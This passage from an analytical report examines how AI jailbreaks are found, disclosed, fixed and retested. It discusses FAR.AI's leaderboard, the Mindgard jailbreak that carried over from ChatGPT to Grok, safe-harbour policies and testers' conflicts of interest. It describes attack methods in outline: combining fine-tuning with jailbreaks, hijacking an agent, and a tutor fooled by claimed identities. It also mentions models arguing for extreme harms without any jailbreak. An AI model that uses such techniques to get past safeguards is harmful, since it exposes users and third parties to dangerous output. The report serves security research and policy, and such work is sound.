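Struppek and colleagues treat the result as a warning about open weights. Nobody can patch the copies already in circulation, so a working jailbreak stays useful indefinitely. But they ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's official API, where DeepSeek could have screened requests for an attack that was already public, and could still do so after the report. The result therefore shows failures in the model's training and in DeepSeek's hosted service that open weights don't explain.

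Closed models can also keep known weaknesses across several versions. In 2024, FAR.AI found that combining jailbreaks with fine-tuning was an especially effective way to remove a model's safeguards. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that a year later this still worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as on the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI and Google could have limited or withdrawn their fine-tuning services, but these services have many legitimate users.

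FAR.AI's policy is to tell developers about weaknesses they can patch and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. Keeping a weakness secret for a long time protects people less when the model has open weights, because the developer cannot use that time to repair existing copies. A public warning lets companies that run the model add filters or switch to another model. It may also help attackers find the weakness, so a tester can reasonably publish the attack's success rate and withhold its text, though in DeepSeek's case the text was already public.

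Developers of open-weight models can reduce the problem by looking for weaknesses before release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which gave it time to fix problems while it still controlled every copy. That is short compared with the roughly three months that the UK institute and OpenAI spent on repeated tests in 2025, and any weakness found after release will remain in the published files.

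### Replies and silence

Two of the four developers covered by FAR.AI's leaderboard commented on the results. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said people should not take the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google tests its models extensively and uses several layers of protection. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman attributed Claude's good result to sustained investment in safeguards, and said the company continues to develop them as attacks become more sophisticated. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

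Shah is right that the leaderboard does not measure how much a jailbreak would help an attacker, but his reply does not dispute that the attacks worked. FAR.AI does not claim that its assessment is comprehensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the test as a floor and warns that a good result is "not a certificate of safety". A model can fail a minimum test even if nobody has examined all its safeguards.

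FAR.AI also claims that every weakness it found involves a known type of attack that other developers already defend against. If so, Google and SpaceXAI had practical ways to improve, but Shah's assurance was too general to show whether Google adopted them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI policy at Stanford University, asked why only some companies use these defences, and none of the replies answered her question.

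Anthropic's explanation is consistent with the UK institute's view that investment in safeguards matters more than a model's general ability. But the leaderboard measured only what the attacks achieved, so it cannot show how much Anthropic spent or which of its safeguards accounted for the result. Because companies have a reason to accept flattering results and question unflattering ones, both replies should be judged on their evidence.

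The two companies that did not answer were at opposite ends of the leaderboard, so their silence does not indicate how well their models performed. It is also weak evidence about what they did next, since SpaceXAI's later Grok 4.7 ranked far higher than Grok 4.5 in F5 Labs' security index.

The same caution applies to Z.ai. The Next Web reports that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from the news site TechCrunch about SaferAI's findings. The missing framework is the more serious problem because it leaves outsiders with no stated standard for judging the release. The unanswered questions show poor communication with reporters, but Z.ai took precautions before it published GLM-5.3's weights.

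A journalist's question also differs from a private security report. The press office may decline to comment while engineers work on a fix, as the Deep Research case suggests. Judging how a developer handles reports requires knowing when it received each one, whether it confirmed the problem and what a later test found.

### One weakness in two products

Reporting a weakness to one company does not protect the users of another. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, the security company Mindgard found in July 2026 that a jailbreak that had produced graphic sexual and violent images in ChatGPT also worked on Grok. The prompt contained no explicit request for such content. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said people could adapt the technique to make fake images of real individuals.

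When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard had recorded a successful attempt the weekend before and explained that it can take several tries. Both accounts could be accurate even if SpaceXAI had changed nothing. Suppose the jailbreak worked once in ten attempts. The chance that ten independent attempts would all fail is:

0.9¹⁰ = 35%

SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios, so the refusals could also have resulted from a quick patch. The company warns in its terms of service that Grok may produce sexual or violent material if users choose certain features or use suggestive language. This lets adult users know what to expect but does not show whether the company considers this particular behaviour a fault.

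The transfer from ChatGPT to Grok suggests that the two products shared a type of weakness, though different companies built them. If a tester reports such a weakness only to the first developer, the others may learn of it from the public report, at the same time as potential attackers. Telling several developers at once, as FAR.AI did with its persuasion results, avoids this. It also gives them all the same chance to respond, which makes later differences between their models easier to interpret.

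### What bug bounties leave out

Some companies offer bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report flaws in their products. Only certain flaws qualify, and jailbreaks often don't fit the rules well. Landymore reports in *It’s Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* that researchers at Ben-Gurion University told leading developers about a universal jailbreak that worked on models from early 2025. Some did not respond, and others replied that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bug bounty programmes.

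The companies' replies alone do not prove Landymore's conclusion that they don't care, since a company can refuse to pay for a report and still use it. The researchers' finding that the attack still worked on many of the models after being known for over seven months is stronger evidence. These results predate most of the present system-level safeguards, so they are evidence about how developers handled reports at the time, not about current models.

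Companies have some practical reasons to treat jailbreaks separately from ordinary software flaws. An ordinary flaw usually has an identifiable cause, and engineers can check whether they have removed it. With jailbreaks, a small change in wording can produce what looks like a new attack. Many of FAR.AI's jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overlapped, so a company that paid for each one would pay many times for the same few ideas.

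Fair bounties for jailbreaks are also hard to set. Anthropic says that developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and has proposed one for discussion. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour, while others give access to a wide range of dangerous help. With an agreed scale, a bounty programme could pay more for more severe jailbreaks, and Shah could have stated how severe he considered those in Gemini.

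A programme could limit payments to universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous domains. This would concentrate money on the worst cases, but it would exclude an attack that worked on half the requests in a domain. It would also exclude reports of models arguing for extreme harms, because they did so without any jailbreak. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking. Under rules that covered only software, an outsider might be paid for reporting the flaws but have no way to submit the hijacking.

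A bug bounty that excludes jailbreaks need not cause problems if the company has another channel for reporting them and someone responds to the reports. Without such a channel, researchers have less reason to keep a jailbreak private, and the company may not learn of it until it becomes public.

### How to test a fix

Even a prompt fix needs a retest, and a few failed attacks may not be enough. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. If OpenAI had changed nothing, five attempts in a row would all have failed with a probability of only 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For an attack that originally worked once in ten attempts, five failures would happen 59% of the time without any fix. To be 95% confident that an attack now works less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent failures in a row:

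0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

This calculation concerns only the reported attack. Suppose the homework tutor's developer responds to the teacher's report by blocking any message that contains the words "I am a teacher". The original attack will fail every time, but a pupil who claims to be the headmistress, or who writes the same claim in French, may still get the solutions. The developer hasn't fixed the underlying problem, which is that the tutor acts on whatever users say about themselves.

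A better retest includes variations that the developer has not seen. For example, a reported attack and 20 variations of it might each work about half the time before a fix. If the reported attack never works after the fix but the variations still succeed 45% of the time, the developer has blocked little more than one wording. If the variations succeed only 5% of the time, the fix is much more general. FAR.AI kept some attacks out of its leaderboard, and withheld attacks like these can later help show whether developers have improved their defences or only adapted to the published test.

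Testers also need to check that the fix has not made the model refuse harmless requests.

Such retests are rare because the tester, the developer or both must repeat the work after the publicity has passed. Even the UK institute, which had found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, could not verify OpenAI's fix.

A fix can also disappear when the developer replaces the model. Gemini's persuasion results changed sharply from one version to the next, so nobody could have predicted how Gemini 3 Pro would behave by retesting the June 2025 release. Developers can guard against this by adding each reported attack and its variations to the tests they run before every release. For an open-weight model, a fix can reach every copy only if the developer makes it before release.

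## Who runs the tests and what gets published

A model may have few published weaknesses because it is safe, or because few people could test it and publish what they found. Readers comparing published results therefore need to know who had access to each model, who paid for the testing and what the testers left out.

### Permission to test

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and attack it for months without its developer's permission, but testers of a closed model have to use a service whose terms usually forbid such attacks.

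OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, prohibit customers from using the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards". Customers who break these rules can lose access, although they can appeal. The changelog doesn't mention either ban among the latest changes, so both probably predate this version.

OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", which makes it hard to tell when a benchmark becomes unsolicited safety testing. Testing how well a model solves equations is presumably fine, but sending it hundreds of requests for help with weapons to see whether it refuses may not be. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners for particular uses.

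Customers also may not get round safeguards to extract a model's protected reasoning, which testers of downloaded weights can simply read.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". If the company suspects a violation, it may warn users, limit their use or close their accounts. Banned users are not allowed to return through another account. The policy also applies to people who use Claude through a cloud provider or another company's product.

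Researchers in Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work are still subject to this ban, since Anthropic states that the usage policy applies in full. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply for the programme's "Defense Access" tier, which relaxes some safeguards for tasks such as analysing malware. Even the "Red Team Access" tier, which is for people who use Claude to attack systems with the owner's permission, does not permit attacks on Claude itself.

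### Safe harbours

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned that developers' terms discouraged useful research because researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. The paper called for a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to punish research done in good faith. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that none of the seven leading developers Longpre's team examined offered comprehensive protection.

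In 2026, companies can adopt the AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise from HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws. The promise covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. HackerOne says that adopters agree not to take legal action against researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms and to support them if a third party makes a claim. Adopters should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards.

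Each organisation has to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default for new programmes. Opting in does not change which systems are open to testing, so a company that lists only its website has still not invited anyone to test its model.

The promise covers only AI systems the organisation owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. Suppose the homework tutor runs on Claude and its maker adopts the safe harbour. A teacher could then test the tutor without fear of legal action from its maker, but she would still need Anthropic's permission to jailbreak Claude. If the tutor ran on an open-weight model, she could download that model and test it herself, but her tests would not cover any filters the tutor's maker had added.

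### Official access and its limits

Some testers have agreements with developers, and a few, such as CAISI and the UK institute, have tested closed models with system-level safeguards turned off. The developer decides who gets such access and for how long.

Several testers said they now have days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how many prompts they can send. The first stage of FAR.AI's leaderboard test tried 1,500 attacks on 40 requests each, for a total of 60,000 prompts per model. At ten prompts a minute, that stage alone would take more than four days.

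Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' "good side" because companies grant access voluntarily. He believes the short deadlines and limited access result from this dependence. That dependence could also make testers reluctant to publish embarrassing results, although Axios gives no example. Another weakness, according to Transformer, is that companies have no obligation to act on what testers tell them.

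Good tests can also be expensive for any type of model. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its head, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 20 flaws for a benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of testing models.

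### How access affects the count

Easier access probably increases the number of published weaknesses in open-weight models relative to closed ones. Suppose an open-weight and a closed model each have 50 weaknesses, and each team that tests a model has a 10% chance of finding any particular one. If 20 teams test the open-weight model and three test the closed one, the expected numbers of weaknesses they find are:

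open-weight model: 50 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = about 44

closed model: 50 × (1 − 0.9³) = about 14

Someone who counted published weaknesses would think the open-weight model was three times as weak, although the two models were equally so.

An account ban that stops a tester may also stop a real attacker, in which case the missing result partly reflects a safeguard that works. But a criminal may open another account under a false name, which a university researcher who follows the rules won't do. Persistent attacks are probably the most under-reported because they give the developer the most chances to notice.

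Public attention can have the opposite effect. Many people try to jailbreak ChatGPT whether or not OpenAI allows it, while far fewer examine an obscure model on Hugging Face. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) claims that dedicated independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist". The bias against open-weight models is therefore likely to be strongest for famous ones such as DeepSeek's. A lack of published weaknesses in a little-known model is almost no evidence that it is safe.

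### CAISI's mandate

Testers' interests can influence which models they test, which questions they ask and how they present the answers. Readers can't judge a result's accuracy from the tester's interests alone, because accuracy also depends on the method.

According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek under the US AI Action Plan, which requires federal evaluation of foreign AI systems. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and officials presented its report as a warning about "adversary AI". The US government had an interest in the result because it wants other countries to buy American technology.

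The mandate helps explain what the evaluation covered. Besides security, CAISI compared the models' performance, cost and adoption, and tested how often they repeated narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. US developers had little reason to worry about that last test, and a Chinese agency might have tested for American narratives instead.

A test's method should be judged separately from the tester's neutrality. CAISI's account of how it ran the DeepSeek jailbreak test has gaps that would be just as serious in a neutral tester's report. CAISI documented its later GLM-5.2 assessment much better, and the findings were too mixed to support a simple warning.

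The mandate also affects where CAISI's findings appear. CAISI published its own reports on the Chinese models, while most of the detail about the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent came from OpenAI. Counting only the weaknesses in CAISI's reports would therefore understate the flaws its testers have found in US models.

### Companies that sell protection

Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when customers conclude that a model needs extra protection. Both of its jailbreak studies support that conclusion. Cisco also develops security-focused open models and told Axios that it had built an internal benchmark for them because existing tests were inadequate. When every model scores 95% on a public benchmark, Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, suspects that companies are training on it. A private benchmark avoids this problem, but outsiders cannot check whether it favours Cisco's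 models.

Cisco's researchers published some results that do little to help sell security products, such as the much lower attack success rates of Amazon's models in conversation. Cisco's commercial interest also does not explain why its two studies are hard to compare.

Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned and published Superagent's study comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models. The study found that the open-weight models did much worse under adaptive attack, although a cloud company might be expected to favour models that its customers can host on its service. The study recommends adding guardrails built for the particular model, and Superagent suggests developing them as a next step, so the result supports a possible future product.

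Superagent used the same model, GLM-5.2, to attack all four targets, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked again and survived an attempt to dismiss it as a false positive. The study also reports the number of successes and attempts behind each score. Most scores are based on only about 12 attempts, so one more success would change a score by about eight points. For this reason, Superagent tells readers not to treat the results as a precise ranking.

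The paper also discloses that Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, the model that ranked first, helped to run the study and write it up. This does not show that the results were biased in Claude's favour, since GLM-5.2 carried out the attacks, but repeating the study without Claude's help would be a better check for bias than the disclosure alone.

Superagent attributes most of the gap to the protections around Claude, but acknowledges that it did not measure this. It accessed the open-weight models through APIs, two of them run by the models' developers, and added no filters. It excluded requests that a provider blocked before they reached the model, so that those blocks would not count in the model's favor. Excluding them removes some of the effect of hosting, but an output filter could still have improved Claude's results.

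### Testers who work for the companies they rank

Gray Swan sells security testing and protection to the developers it ranks. When it announced a $40 million funding round, it said that 11 recent system cards for frontier models cite its work, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and that it would deepen its partnerships with such companies. It also developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear on its tracker. In response to concerns about these ties, Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica.

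The prompt-injection results give some support to this claim. Nvidia's Nemotron was the easiest model to hijack, and a tester trying to please Nvidia would be unlikely to publish that result. But a commercial relationship can help a company even if the tester is honest. Developers that use Gray Swan's tests before release can fix the weaknesses those tests reveal, and their models may then do better on similar public tests than on unfamiliar ones.

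FAR.AI's leaderboard raises the same issue, although FAR.AI is a nonprofit. Its testers had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find weaknesses in their safeguards, and these companies' models did best on the leaderboard. If the companies blocked attacks that FAR.AI's team knew, their models became safer, but the leaderboard may overstate how well they resist other attacks. Most of the attacks FAR.AI used came from public sources, which should limit the two companies' advantage.

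Nvidia also influences the definitions that other testers use. On 1 December 2026, it launched Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools developed with Microsoft and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Contributors include Cisco and Scale AI. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built Nvidia and Microsoft's list of risks into an index that ranks both open-weight and closed models.

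Anyone can inspect Model Risk Bench because the code is public. Shared definitions make results easier to compare, but they also make agreement between testers less informative, because two rankings that use the same list of risks may both miss a danger that the list leaves out.

### What FAR.AI held back

Timm and colleagues' leaderboard report leaves out details that could help people misuse models. For example, it labels individual attack components in one chart with numbers instead of names, and prints only shortened versions of two successful jailbreaks.

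FAR.AI gave frontier companies an unredacted copy of its report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It also sent the affected companies the full transcripts. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted report by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

These rules let qualified people check the work without FAR.AI having to publish working attacks. Most readers can check FAR.AI's arithmetic but cannot repeat the tests, and a student or new researcher may have trouble getting the full version. A competitor of Google or SpaceXAI can also ask for the full version, which is useful if the same attacks might work on its own models, but FAR.AI must then trust each company with information about the others' weaknesses.

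Developers who see a draft can catch mistakes, such as a model tested with the wrong settings, but they can also press for milder wording. Testers can help readers judge the developers' influence by publishing the corrections that developers requested and saying which ones were accepted.

How much a report leaves out also affects whether readers can dispute its findings. Ubicloud's published study describes one successful attack, labeled a "data protection" failure, in which a secret appeared in DeepSeek's reasoning trace but not in its final answer. The instructions had forbidden the model to reveal the secret in its final answer, so a reader may reasonably think that the model followed them and that the operator should have protected the trace. Without those details, the reader would have had to accept the study's label.

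The UK institute reports jailbreak times without naming the systems. This may make companies more willing to cooperate, but customers can't use the results to choose between systems.

### Results without a jailbreak

FAR.AI found no weakness in its tests of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it put these null results directly below the headline of its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It also reported null results for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

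Leaving out results can distort the record even if every published figure is correct. Suppose five teams test the same model and measure attack success rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 18% and 30%. The average is 12%. If only the two teams with rates above 10% publish, the published average is 24%.

FAR.AI had good reason to publicise its null results, because the contrast with Grok and Gemini was the main story. A test in which all four models resisted every attack would probably have attracted less attention. Timm and colleagues plan to update the leaderboard with each major frontier model release. If they do so whatever the results, readers will see null results that might otherwise go unpublished.

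### Audits and official evaluations

New rules could fill gaps left by voluntary testing. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. How much these add to the public record will depend on whether auditors attack the models or mainly check that a company follows its own safety procedures, and on how much of each audit the company must publish. Customers could not learn how often jailbreaks succeed from a report that only confirms the company followed its procedures.

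Requiring audits could be useful even for developers that publish their models' weights, because outsiders can test the weights but cannot see which dangerous abilities the company knew about before release or what it did about them. However, Illinois would find it hard to enforce such a requirement against a foreign company that only publishes files and does no business in the state.

The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself when a developer's information is insufficient or when the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means and fine a developer that refuses, so it depends much less on developers' goodwill than testers without such powers do. These enforcement powers began in August 2026.

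The Act also applies to open-weight models. Some open-source developers are exempt from its documentation duties, but not if their models pose "systemic risk", which is presumed when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. When a model's weights are already public, the power to demand access is most useful for examining what isn't in the download, such as the filters on the developer's own service.

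The public may still not see official evaluations in full, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets. The evaluations may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a model can already cause harm during training or internal tests, and Axios reports that some evaluators want outside testing to begin at that stage. Open-weight models offer no advantage at that stage, because outsiders need the developer's permission to test them until it publishes the weights.
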